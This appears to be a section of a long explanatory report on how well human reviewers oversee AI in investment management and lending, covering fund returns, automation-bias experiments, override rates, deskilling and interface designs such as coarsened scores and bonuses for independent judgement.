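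Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, used hedge funds' trades to estimate how much the firms relied on generative AI. They first measured how well ordinary financial data explained the trades, then added information that ChatGPT had drawn from companies' conference calls. The more the added information helped explain a firm's trades, the more the firm seemed to rely on generative AI. By this measure, 21% of hedge fund firms used it in 2022 and close to 60% in 2024. Moving from the bottom quarter of firms to the top quarter, ranked by reliance, was associated with 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points of extra return a year.

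Small and young hedge fund firms had no significant gains, and neither did investment companies other than hedge funds. Firms with AI specialists gained the most. Everyone could buy the same tool, so the people and data around it seem to have made the difference. But those people may have helped by asking better questions or connecting the tool to better data, rather than by overriding its answers.

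### Do AI-driven funds trade alike?

Chen, Sialm and Xu found that the returns of AI-driven hedge funds moved together less than those of other hedge funds. The average correlation between the returns of two AI-driven funds was 0.021, against 0.124 for two other funds in the same strategy category. This is evidence against the argument that people are needed for diversity because funds with similar models would make the same mistakes together. If an investor split her money equally among 20 funds, and each fund's return typically varied by 10 percentage points a year, her total return would vary by about 2.6 points with AI-driven funds and 4.1 with the others.

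An earlier draft reached the opposite conclusion. Its abstract, from August 2025, reports that AI funds move together more than other funds do, while the abstract revised in May 2026 reports that they move together less. Neither abstract explains the reversal, but a change in the comparison group could. Most AI-driven hedge funds follow similar strategies, trading widely across markets such as currencies and bonds, and funds with the same strategy tend to rise and fall together. AI funds could therefore appear to move together more when compared with hedge funds of every kind, an effect that disappears when they are compared with funds in the same category. This explanation is a guess, and until the researchers account for the reversal, the finding is less certain than its precise figures make it seem.

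Research on trades is less comforting than research on returns. *Implications of AI Usage for Financial Stability* (Leung, Wong and Lu, 2025), by three researchers at Hong Kong's central bank, compared 2,698 share funds whose prospectuses described AI in their investment decisions with 2,374 similar funds that didn't mention it. When other AI-driven funds raised their combined holding of an asset by 1%, an AI-driven fund raised its own by about 0.18%. The equivalent figure for the other funds was 0.14%.

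The overlap depended on how the funds used AI. Funds that used it to value assets traded in line with one another (0.20) but not with funds that used AI for other purposes (−0.03). In stressed months, funds that used AI to gauge market sentiment cut their holdings of shares and other risky assets by roughly 10%, while funds without AI cut theirs by about 2% on the main measure of stress. Funds that used AI for valuation bought slightly more. A regulator worried about a rush to sell would therefore want to know what each fund uses AI for, as well as how many funds use it.

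Leung and colleagues caution that people may still have taken part in these funds' decisions. If so, their involvement did not stop the funds from trading alike. Funds run by people also crowd into the same shares. HedgeCo's *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) reports Goldman Sachs figures on three kinds of hedge fund: human stock pickers, systematic funds and firms that mix strategies. There was no day from the pandemic to the end of 2025 on which all three lost more than 0.8%, but there were three such days in 2026, most recently 15 October, when investors were selling AI companies' shares.

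### AI that trades alone

Public contests give the most direct evidence on language models that trade without a person. In Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1, eight leading models traded American technology shares for two weeks in four contests, with $10,000 each per contest. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that together they lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. Some traded far too often. In one contest, the Chinese model Qwen made 1,418 trades, while Grok 4.20 made 158 on the same instructions. A blogger who tracked 11 such contests found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model made money in only two.

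Two weeks is a very short test, and companies have released better models since. The models also lacked a hedge fund's data and its cheap, skilful trading. Nof1's founder says that language models can't make money without an elaborate system around them, but Nof1 sells a system for building trading agents. No human traders competed on the same terms, and most professional fund managers also trail the market.

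Audited records are scarce. HIAI, which lets its model choose the shares, has existed only since the summer of 2026. Bridgewater's AI fund has a longer history and can be compared with Pure Alpha, the firm's flagship, although managers reportedly sign off on the AI fund's trades. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers Of 2025* (2026), CNA's *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund gains 8.1% in first half amid market volatility* (2026) and Reuters' *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund posts double-digit gains this year, sources say*. All three articles rely on unnamed sources, and the returns are unaudited.

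| Period | AI fund | Pure Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 11% | 34% |
| First half of 2026 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| First nine months of 2026 | 16.4% | 18.4% |

Human judgement appears to have added 23 percentage points in 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026. Going further back would probably change the answer again, because Pure Alpha earned less than 3% a year between 2012 and 2024, before the AI fund had much of a record. The AI fund's average annual return since its launch in late 2023 also rose from 11.3% to 13.2% in three months. The two funds may also take different amounts of risk, which these figures don't show.

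### Why returns are a weak test

Suppose a manager's overrides add *d* points a year to what the AI would have earned alone, but the yearly difference typically varies by *s* points because of luck. A firm needs about (2*s*/*d*)² years of results before it can be reasonably sure that the gain is real. If *d* is 2 and *s* is 5, that takes 25 years. If the manager adds 1 point, it takes 100. Studies of thousands of funds need fewer years of results because they average out the luck, but they can't show whether any one manager should keep the final say.

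CFA Institute's *Most Asset Managers Already 'Use AI.' Few Turn It Into Alpha* (2026) describes a model portfolio, with no client money in it, run by the portfolio manager Michael Schopf. AI models screen thousands of companies and are used to find flaws in his arguments, but he makes each decision. In its first ten months the portfolio beat an index of world shares by 14 percentage points before fees. If such a portfolio typically differs from the index by 10 points a year, about one unskilled manager in 16 would do as well by luck. Schopf acknowledges that ten months is a short record compared with twenty years.

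Even a much longer record would not show what his judgement added. His first reaction to one of his best picks, an electrical contractor, was to pass on it. He looked further only because the screen had found it, so in that case the AI corrected his judgement. He would learn more by also tracking the roughly 100 companies on the screen's shortlist and checking whether the ones he chose did better than the rest.

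The same post cites Mercer's finding that only 8% of asset managers report a measurable improvement in returns. Luck affects any one fund's results so much that it is unclear how even these managers could be sure of the improvement.

Funds that fail also drop out of the comparison. Suppose five of ten AI funds earn 10% and five lose 4%, an average of 3%. If three of the losers close, the surviving seven average 6%. QRFT, the AI-run fund that closed in July 2026, would not appear in a list of the AI funds on sale today.

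Language models also become obsolete long before a firm could collect 25 years of results, and a manager's good reasons for distrusting last year's model may not apply to this year's. Live results from the old model help in judging the new one only to the extent that the two make similar mistakes.

Secrecy distorts the evidence on both AI trading and human judgement. Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund firm Coatue, has seen no AI trading bot with a lasting edge, but he expects outsiders won't hear about the first ones that work. A firm that found its managers' overrides were losing money would also have reason to keep quiet, because its clients are paying for those managers.

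## Do the people with the final say check the AI or defer to it?

The European investment firm H2O Asset Management invests by judgement, betting on how economies, currencies and interest rates will move. At first, its AI system suggested specific trades. Its technology chief, Timothée Consigny, explained in a Hedgeweek article by Fei Thompson that the firm removed the suggestions after seeing that its portfolio managers were deferring to them too heavily.

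In Hedgeweek's *AI doesn’t have an ego, that’s gold for an investor*, Consigny describes an "AI manifesto" that H2O wrote before it began using generative AI. It required a human in the loop at all times and banned the use of AI for live trading signals, though H2O may not have counted a suggestion to a manager as a signal. Either way, the managers had the final say throughout, and this didn't stop them from deferring to the AI.

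H2O now uses AI to help managers ask better questions. One tool, the Sensor, reads outside research picked by the managers and shows where the sources agree and differ. In Consigny's example, a manager loads reports from ten banks, learns that nine agree and one doesn't, and phones an analyst at the tenth bank to find out why. Another tool, the Mirror, searches transcripts of the firm's investment meetings for repeated stories, weak challenges and signs of bias, such as reluctance to accept a loss. Consigny says in Alpha Events' *Inside a Generative Macro Fund* that people are more disciplined in meetings when they know someone may review the discussion. In January 2026 H2O launched a fund that uses both tools. Hedgeweek reports that the fund does not rely on AI for trading signals or for deciding how much to put into each investment.

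The Sensor leaves more of the thinking to the manager, because learning that one bank disagrees doesn't tell her what to buy. But it still influences what she notices, and she may stop reading the other nine reports. Consigny himself warns that AI becomes a risk if managers stop reading full documents and forming their own opinions. The Mirror could also make people cautious. A junior analyst with a half-formed doubt, for example, might keep quiet because the software is recording her.

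Consigny gave no figures on how often managers followed the AI's suggestions or how those trades turned out. If the AI's ideas were better than the managers' own, deferring to the AI made money, and clients lost out when H2O removed the suggestions. H2O also had a commercial reason to remove the suggestions, since it sells its managers' judgement.

### When the AI is wrong

To tell whether people defer too much, researchers need to know when the AI is wrong, which they can arrange in an experiment. Greg Bond of Man Group used the term "cognitive surrender" to warn of employees becoming overly dependent on what AI produces, according to Hedgeweek. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses it more specifically to mean adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own reasoning. An analyst who uses a calculator to work out a profit margin is still doing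 the reasoning, but she isn't if she asks a chatbot whether to buy the pump maker's shares and takes its answer as her own view.

Shaw and Nave first gave 359 people seven puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About a third of the participants worked alone. The rest could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly set up to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

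People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, although they consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average, against 65 for people without AI.

When people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 80% of the time. Some of them would have given the same tempting answer anyway, so that figure overstates how much they deferred. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure.

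Deferring to the AI wasn't a bad policy overall, even though the AI was wrong about half the time. People with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, more than people without it. On these figures, access to the AI helps whenever it is right more than about 36% of the time. But if it were right 95% of the time and people used it the same way, they would solve only about 69% of the puzzles, far fewer than the AI alone, because they often wouldn't ask it.

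In another experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer and told them at once whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed its right answers slightly more often. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Finance has plenty of money at stake, but feedback comes slowly. A loan officer may wait a year or more to see a default. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI could succeed, but gains may flow to capital and early adopters*, Bond said a strategy that holds positions for six months has produced perhaps a hundred observations in all of modern market history. H2O's managers, who bet on whole economies, probably couldn't have learned from results alone when to distrust the system.

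Sometimes the right response to an AI's recommendation is to say "I don't know yet" and ask for more documents. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) finds that AI advice makes people less willing to say this, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. The AI in that experiment was almost always wrong, and the one in Shaw and Nave's was wrong about half the time. Neither experiment tested people in the position of a loan officer who has seen 200 sound recommendations in a row before a bad one. She may trust the AI more than these participants did, usually with good reason.

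The experiments also tested general reasoning and involved no customers, files or risk to careers. Professionals sometimes make the mistake of deferring too little, as the loan officers in Zhejiang did when they overrode the AI on most of the loans they approved.

### Traffic lights in German banks

Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, studied what affects bank staff's control over German consumer loans of up to about €1 million. They held a roundtable with 13 experts from banks, credit bureaus, research and consumer groups, then interviewed 19 experts in 13 sessions. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders, and the others included people from the credit agency SCHUFA, the financial regulator BaFin and debt counselling services.

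At these banks too, software recommends a decision only in clear cases. It shows the front-desk adviser a green light for approval, a red one for refusal, and a yellow one if she should send the application to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the software.

Staff can also depart from the recommendation or bypass the software. One adviser described a man who had taken severance pay ten months before his pension was due to start. The money easily covered the gap, but the software classed him as having no income. But staff who can override the software can also refuse good customers. Another adviser saw nothing wrong with a business customer, but a colleague objected that the bank had once had a default in the same industry.

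The experts described several things that weaken this control:

- **Misunderstanding the software.** The systems followed fixed rules that managers had set, yet some of the staff who used them every day called them AI and overestimated what they could do.
- **Bonuses and promotions.** These may reward the amount lent more than accurate forecasts.
- **Fear of blame.** Staff who expect serious consequences for one wrong decision may be less willing to depart from the software's recommendation.
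- **Rigid forms.** If there is no box for severance pay, the adviser has to notice the problem and know that she may work around it.
- **Routine.** Experience makes an analyst faster, but she may apply a familiar pattern to a case it doesn't fit.
- **Unrecorded errors.** If nobody documents the software's mistakes, it won't improve, and staff won't learn when to distrust it.

Fear of blame can make a careful person defer. Suppose an officer is sure that the software is wrong to refuse the man with severance pay. If she overrides it and he repays, probably nobody will notice, but if he defaults, her manager will ask why she overrode it. Following the software protects her however good her judgement is, so telling her to be more attentive won't help.

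The study shows how control can weaken but not how often it does. Züger and colleagues collected no data on loan outcomes and did not compare these banks with a fully automated lender. They relied on experts' descriptions, and people who work in lending have reason to stress that humans make the decisions. The study covers only Germany. The software didn't use machine learning, and staff might defer more to a model that is more accurate and less transparent.

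### Four hundred recommendations a day

In the traffic-light system, analysts have time for the yellow cases because software and advisers deal with the rest. But suppose one person has to approve all 400 recommendations that an AI system makes each day, ten times as many as the fund manager's agents made in the earlier example. In an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each one instead of 12 minutes. If a proper check takes the full 12 minutes, the firm would need ten people to check everything.

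Suppose also that 20 of the 400 recommendations are wrong. If she picks 40 at random, checks them properly and approves the rest unread, she will find about two of the mistakes. She would catch more by spending 72 seconds on each recommendation, as long as she noticed more than one mistake in ten. Skimming can therefore be a sensible use of her time, but it finds only mistakes visible at a glance. She might spot an extra zero in a loan amount, but not a score based on another company's accounts.

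In a second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of their 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut the share of puzzles people solved without AI from 47% to 33%. It barely changed how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers, but those who rejected a wrong answer found the right one less than a third of the time, compared with about three quarters across all three experiments. A hurried reviewer may sense that something is wrong with a file and still make the wrong decision.

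AI gives people more to check. In Morningstar's account, the senior analysts whose time AI is supposed to free are also the people best able to catch its errors. Those errors are hard to find because they are occasional and look plausible. A faulty spreadsheet formula usually makes the same mistake every time, so an analyst who finds it once can correct it everywhere, but a language model may report the debts of 49 companies correctly and get the fiftieth wrong. Giving the model verified documents helps, but someone still has to check that it used them correctly.

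### What an override rate shows

The simplest measure of whether reviewers are checking is how often they override the AI, but a good model and a careless reviewer can produce the same rate. Suppose the model is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its mistakes and wrongly rejects a share *f* of its good recommendations. The override rate is then *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*. Three very different situations give a rate of 2%:

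| For every 1,000 recommendations | Model's mistakes | Mistakes corrected | Good recommendations rejected | Overrides | Wrong decisions in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, careful reviewer | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Poor model, careless reviewer | 200 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 180 |
| Middling model, reviewer who overrides at random | 100 | 2 | 18 | 20 | 116 |

A frightened reviewer can also have a low correction rate. She may notice 60 mistakes and correct only the 20 where she could easily defend the correction to her manager.

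The override rate is more useful alongside an independent estimate of how often the model is wrong. If an audit of randomly chosen files finds that 10% of the recommendations are wrong, and reviewers override 2%, they are missing at least eight mistakes in ten, even if every override is right. A firm can also compare reviewers by assigning files to them at random. If one officer overrides 1% of recommendations and another overrides 8%, the difference can't be due to the model, though the rates alone don't show which officer is right. Changes over time are harder to interpret, because a falling rate might mean that the model has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking. But if audits show that the model is getting worse and the override rate stays the same, the reviewers probably haven't noticed.

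A high override rate doesn't mean people are checking well either. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the AI rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. Because the AI was wrong about half the time, they overrode it about 14% of the time. A manager who saw only that rate might think people were checking carefully, when they had accepted four out of five wrong answers. If the AI had been wrong only 5% of the time and people had rejected right and wrong answers at the same rates, they would have overridden it about 8% of the time, and about seven in eight overrides would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

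### Who will be able to check the AI later?

A firm with enough reviewers today may not have enough people able to do the job in ten years. Morningstar, drawing on its 2026 interviews with investment firms, calls this "the oversight trap". AI is taking over roughly the tasks from which junior staff learned to think about investments, such as summarising documents and analysing company results. eFinancialCareers notes that many top portfolio managers began as analysts doing this kind of work for an established manager.

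Suppose an investment firm hires ten juniors a year, and after eight years two of each ten have become analysts who can reliably spot an AI's mistakes. If the firm now hires only four a year, it will eventually produce fewer than one such analyst a year, but it won't notice a shortage until the mid-2030s. Until then it can hire experienced people from competitors. Each firm therefore saves money by leaving the training to others, but if they all do, there will be too few experienced people to hire.

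The best evidence that professionals can lose skills by relying on AI comes from medicine. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI during endoscopies (camera examinations of the inside of the body) became worse at diagnosis without it. Those doctors lost a skill they already had, which differs from Morningstar's worry that juniors will never acquire one. The ability to spot something abnormal on a screen may also fade faster than the ability to judge whether a company's debts are too high.

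There seems to be no comparable measurement for analysts or loan officers. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary of Shaw and Nave's research, warns that people who routinely defer to AI may gradually lose the ability to reason independently, without anyone noticing until they need it. That is plausible, but the experiments measured performance on seven puzzles, so they couldn't detect a gradual loss. They do show that a checker's ability matters, since people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers. But the test measured general intelligence, which may have little to do with the skill gained from years of reading company accounts.

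AI might instead help juniors learn faster. Magallanes, a Spanish fund manager, told Morningstar that ChatGPT was like having several junior analysts available around the clock, and that the firm's analysts could cover much more ground. A junior who studies 50 companies a year instead of ten will see more kinds of business and more ways for them to fail. But she will learn from this only if she forms her own view of each company, and with 50 to get through, she has more reason to accept the AI's view.

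People may also need these skills less if software takes over the checking. Morningstar thinks that AI output in investment management still needs heavy expert review, but that people may not always do most of it. In that case, the loss of skill might not make decisions worse. But portfolio managers would be approving recommendations they could not assess themselves, so their approval would be no evidence that the recommendations were sound.

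## Which designs make the human check worth having?

When H2O found its managers deferring to AI, it took away the AI's trade suggestions. A bank that wants to keep its model's recommendations can make smaller changes to what its officers see, when they see it, what they must write down, how it pays them and which files it sends them. Researchers have tested some of these changes on real loans or with experienced lenders, but others only on tasks unrelated to finance.

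### Showing the model's reasons

In a field experiment, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025, *The Power of Disagreement*) had people and an algorithm evaluate loan applications together. The people saw either limited or rich information about each applicant, and either saw the algorithm's reasons or didn't. People and the algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone, though the gain differed among the four combinations.

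Lu told ASU News that seeing the algorithm's reasons made evaluators' overrides more selective, but not much more frequent. Evaluators could spot what the researchers call "self-contradiction", when the factors the algorithm highlights don't fit together. Suppose the software proposes refusing a florist because her income is unstable, but also lists three years of steady deposits in her favour. An evaluator who sees both reasons knows what to check, rather than having to guess which refusals to question.

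Showing evaluators an algorithm's reasons can improve their decisions while barely changing how often they override it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the algorithm is wrong on 50 of 1,000 applications. An evaluator who can't see its reasons overrides it 40 times and is right in 10 of those cases, which leaves 70 wrong decisions. With the reasons, she overrides it 42 times and is right in 28, which leaves 36. Her override rate rises only from 4.0% to 4.2%, but her overrides now reduce the number of errors instead of adding to it.

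More disagreement between people and the algorithm does not by itself improve decisions. Lu says that excessive disagreement led to worse decisions. Wang and colleagues found that when people and the algorithm decided in different ways, the result was more disagreement but no more value. Different errors help when software averages two forecasts, but an evaluator choosing between two answers needs to know which one is right.

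The evaluators' corrections mostly helped good applicants whom the algorithm would have refused, without significantly increasing bad approvals. With figures like the bakery's, where a good loan earns $2,400, these corrections would matter more to the applicants than to the bank.

A model's reasons can also mislead. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) studied counsellors at a public employment service who used a prediction model. They argue that an explanation can draw a person's attention to the factor that conflicts with her beliefs, and away from others that matter. For example, an officer who thinks that years in one job make an applicant safe might see the model count them as a risk, spend her ten minutes on that puzzle, and never look at the applicant's debts. A conflict among the model's reasons seems to be a better cue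 than a conflict between the model and the officer.

That cue may be weaker with newer AI, because a language model can write a consistent case for a wrong conclusion, leaving the officer no contradiction to notice.

### Enough information to disagree

People also need information to compare the machine's explanations with. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a two-stage experiment with a large Asian microlender. They varied how much information evaluators had, whether evaluators worked with the machine, and whether it provided explanations. Evaluators improved on the machine only when they had both ample information and explanations.

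*Better together* (W. P. Carey News, 2025) describes two sets of information about loan applicants. The smaller had 12 items, such as income and payment history. The larger added about 60 more, including alcohol purchases, phone use, spending on online games and how often the applicant visited cinemas or hospitals. Before the lender introduced AI, nearly 12.8% of its loans defaulted. The default rate was 10.6% when people decided with the larger set, 5.2% when the AI decided alone with it, and 3.1% when people had both the larger set and the AI's explanations.

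On 1,000 loans, people would have prevented about 21 of the AI's 52 defaults. But a default rate covers only the loans a lender makes, and people can lower it by refusing more applicants. So a lender copying this design should also track how many good customers it turns away.

The explanations seem to have made the evaluators think again. When they saw that the AI relied on an unfamiliar item, they connected that item with other facts the AI had neglected. For instance, the AI treated online gaming as an important sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men because they play more. The evaluators reduced that bias by reconsidering.

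The two experiments only partly agree. Wang and colleagues report a general advantage for people working with the algorithm, while Lu and Zhang found one only when people had both ample information and explanations. Both could be right if that combination produced most of the general advantage. The papers also share two authors and have very similar designs, so they may not be independent confirmation.

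Evidence from medicine also suggests that extra information helps. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but more context about the patient did. Such information costs money, though, and Lu advises firms with little data to consider whether to spend their budget on more data or a better model before trying to get people and AI to collaborate.

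### Telling the officer less

If loan officers misuse the information they have, a lender can also improve decisions by giving them less of it. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose replacing the AI's exact score with a few messages, such as "above 50" and "below 50", and calculating where the boundaries should be. Many lenders already use such messages, like the traffic lights in German banks, but often set the boundaries by rule of thumb.

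Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this on about 150 American loan officers, underwriters and processors with an average of 12 years' experience. After ten practice cases, each judged 50 past applications to the lender Home Credit, ten under each of five conditions in random order. The decisions were hypothetical, but Home Credit's records showed who had repaid on time, and participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer. The AI was trained on data from 300,000 applicants.

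| What participants saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.8% |
| The AI's estimate of the chance of repayment, from 0 to 100 | 69.8% |
| Whether the estimate was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Whether the estimate was above 50 | 73.8% |
| Whether the estimate was above 70 | 66.6% |

The message with a cut-off of 50 improved accuracy by 4 points over the exact score and by 6 over no AI. It also saved about three seconds per application compared with the score. The other two cut-offs were no better than having no AI, so simplifying the score helps only if the cut-off is in the right place.

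A hypothetical example shows how giving a loan officer less information can help. She estimates an applicant's chance of repaying, takes a weighted average of her estimate (70%) and the AI's (30%), and approves anyone above 50%. She knows nothing that the AI doesn't, so she should rely on its score alone. If she sees only a message saying whether the score is above or below 50, she treats "above 50" as 80 and "below 50" as 25, the average scores in those two groups. Scores near 50 then influence her more, so she follows the AI more often in those cases.

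| Her own estimate | AI's score | Combined, if she sees the score | Combined, if she sees the message | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 46, refuses | 52, approves | Approve |
| 40 | 95 | 56.5, approves | 52, approves | Approve |
| 60 | 40 | 54, approves | 49.5, refuses | Refuse |
| 35 | 95 | 53, approves | 48.5, refuses | Approve |

The officer decides two of the four cases correctly with the exact score and three with the message. With the message, she treats the first applicant's 60 as an 80, which is enough to outweigh her excessive trust in her own estimate. In the last case, she treats a 95 as an 80 and wrongly refuses. The message helps only if the first and third kinds of applicant together are more common than the last. With a cut-off of 70, the first applicant would be in the lower group. If scores in that group averaged 45, the officer's combined estimate would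 be 41.5, and she would refuse.

In the theory behind the experiment, an officer who weighs all the evidence correctly should see the AI's exact score, because replacing it with a message can only take information away from her. If she weighs the evidence incorrectly and the designer knows what she thinks of an applicant, some message with only two possible values always gives better results than the score. The designer usually doesn't know what she thinks, and Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best cut-off between the two values is then roughly the point at which someone who knew only the score would start approving. This approximation works well if a small change in the cut-off affects few officers' willingness to follow the message, and if the cases in which they follow it are typical of the rest.

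The chance of repayment at which the AI should start recommending approval depends on what mistakes cost. The experiment rewarded correct approvals and correct refusals equally, so its cutoff is 50%, but on the bakery's figures a lender breaks even only at a 91.8% chance of repayment. A bank that used the experiment's cutoff would recommend loans to applicants with a 49% risk of default.

The participants knew nothing useful that the AI didn't, so on average their own views made decisions worse, and the message worked by getting them to follow the AI more closely. Always following the AI would have been right 82% of the time, 8 points more than when people decided, even with the best design. The experiment shows how to limit the loss of accuracy when the law or a firm's policy requires a person to decide, but it doesn't show that the person adds anything.

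A message such as "Above the cut-off for risk" could do harm if the bakery's loan officer knows something the AI doesn't, because she sees the same words whether the estimate is 11% or 30%. If her visit convinces her that the true risk is half the estimate, she should approve the loan at 11% and refuse it at 30%. In July 2025 Dreyfuss and Hoong were running further experiments in which people had information that the AI lacked, such as interviews.

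The result may also depend on who is deciding. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found no benefit from simplified AI scores in a fact-checking test with online participants. Even among the loan specialists, the 50% message raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points over no AI and women's by only 2.6. From the first experiment's data, Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that giving each specialist the cut-off that suits them would improve accuracy by another 2.5 points on average and would change the cut-off for about 45% of them. To test this, Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a second experiment with 200 to 300 loan specialists.

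### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Citadel encourages its analysts to form their own view before they consult AI. A bank could make this a rule by hiding the model's recommendation until the officer has saved her own. This is meant to make her think harder and rely less on the AI.

Dreyfuss and Hoong found no sign of this. In a random tenth of cases, participants saw the AI's signal before the application, and in another random tenth, they gave an estimate only after seeing both. Neither change systematically affected their decisions. The comparison groups were small, however. The participants also had no special knowledge that they might neglect after seeing the AI's signal, so the result may not apply to an officer who has just interviewed the borrower.

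If the officer records her view before seeing the AI's answer, the bank can compare the two. But she has to study each application before she gets any help, so the bank loses much of the time that AI might have saved. It could instead ask for this on a random tenth of applications.

### Making disagreement worth the effort

An officer may defer to AI because checking it is not worth her while. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put this into a formula. Suppose she would be right with probability *P*ₕ if she worked out a case herself, and the AI is right with probability *P*ₐ. She gains *g* for a correct answer and loses *b* for a wrong one, and working out the case costs her effort worth *e*. She does better to accept the AI's answer whenever

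*P*ₐ ≥ *P*ₕ − *e*/(*g* + *b*).

If *g* and *b* are both $1 and the effort is worth 30 cents, the last term is 0.15. She will then accept an AI that is right 75% of the time even if she would be right 89% of the time. This can happen even if she knows both figures and has no automation bias. If *g* and *b* rise to $5, the last term falls to 0.03.

The formula suggests that requiring written reasons only for overrides could discourage officers from disagreeing with the model, since agreeing might take one click and overriding ten minutes of writing. The bank could reduce this difference in effort by also asking for a sentence or two on a random share of agreements. At the Zhejiang lender, longer notes were associated with better decisions, but officers may write more when they have learned more. None of these experiments tested whether requiring written reasons improves decisions.

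Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses instead. They gave 180 online participants five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus 3p if they solved the image themselves rather than accepting the AI's answer. The third earned 3p, plus 6p for solving it themselves only when the AI's confidence was low.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
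|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct answers on images where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonus on every image greatly reduced reliance on the AI and slightly reduced accuracy. Some participants collected the bonus by choosing to solve an image themselves and then entering the AI's answer. If a bank paid officers for independent reviews, they could likewise copy the AI's recommendation into a box marked "own assessment".

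The targeted bonus worked better, especially on images where people had an advantage, but it slowed participants down. Multiplying the averages suggests that they got about 15.4 images right in five minutes with this bonus, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. A bank that wants more careful reviews may therefore need more reviewers. The participants were strangers paid very little to judge images, so we can't infer much about loan officers from the sizes of these effects.

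Rigol and Roth (2023), in *Loan Officers Impede Graduation from Microcredit*, changed how a large microfinance lender paid 243 of its officers. The officers were supposed to recommend good borrowers for larger loans, but their usual pay discouraged them from doing so. After the change, they recommended more borrowers, who repaid better and whose businesses grew more than those of the borrowers recommended before. No AI was involved, but the experiment shows that pay can lead officers to withhold useful knowledge. At the Zhejiang lender, soft information became more useful after the company began to judge officers partly on defaults, though it made the change for everyone at once.

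A bank that pays loan officers for results should count every loan they handle, including those on which they agreed with the model. Counting only failed overrides would reward deference. There are still few experiments on pay for people who work with AI. Mindful AI for Better Business and Society's *Research Paper Map* lists a study of incentive contracts for such work, by Lu and others, as still in analysis.

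### Choosing which files need a person

The bonus for images on which the AI's prediction was uncertain resembles the practice of sending only uncertain cases to people. In lending, though, a case can be uncertain in two ways. A model trained on 50,000 similar borrowers may put an applicant's risk at 8%, next to the cut-off. The estimate is reliable, but the decision is close. Or the model may put the risk at 2%, well below the cut-off, for a kind of business missing from its training data. That estimate deserves little trust. A bank that refers only applicants between two cut-offs sends the first applicant to an officer and approves the second automatically.

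When a model is uncertain, a person won't necessarily do better. *Rise of the Machines* showed this in underwriters' results on difficult car loans. A bank can find out where people do better than the model only by letting them decide some cases of every kind. It could send its officers a random 2% of the files that software would normally settle, including those of applicants with a score of 2%.

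Another routing rule, suggested by the work of Wang and colleagues, would send an officer the files on which the model's reasons conflict. In their experiment, people found the contradictions themselves. Nobody seems to have tested whether software could find them first, or whether officers would become less alert to the ones it missed. None of the lending experiments varied which files went to people, so the case for any routing rule still rests mostly on arithmetic.

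### What a firm should record

To find out whether its reviewers help, a firm needs more than a list of final decisions.

| What to record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The model's version, its score and exactly what the officer saw | Whether results changed because of the model, the screen or the officer |
| The officer's own estimate, saved before she sees the AI's | Whether the AI changed her mind, and in which direction |
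| Her decision, amount, interest rate and term, beside the AI's | Partial overrides, such as lending half the proposed amount |
| Her reason, written at the time | Which kinds of reason lead to good overrides |
| When she opened and closed the file, and how many she had already decided that day | Whether hurry or fatigue affects her decisions |
| How the file reached her | Whether comparisons between officers are fair |
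| Repayments and profit | Whether the decision was a good one |

Some lenders already keep much of this information. Su's bank trial separately records the officer's assessment, the AI's assessment and the officer's final action. Chen and colleagues could compare officers' profits with the AI's at the Zhejiang lender only because the AI proposed an amount, a rate and a term even when it recommended refusing the loan.

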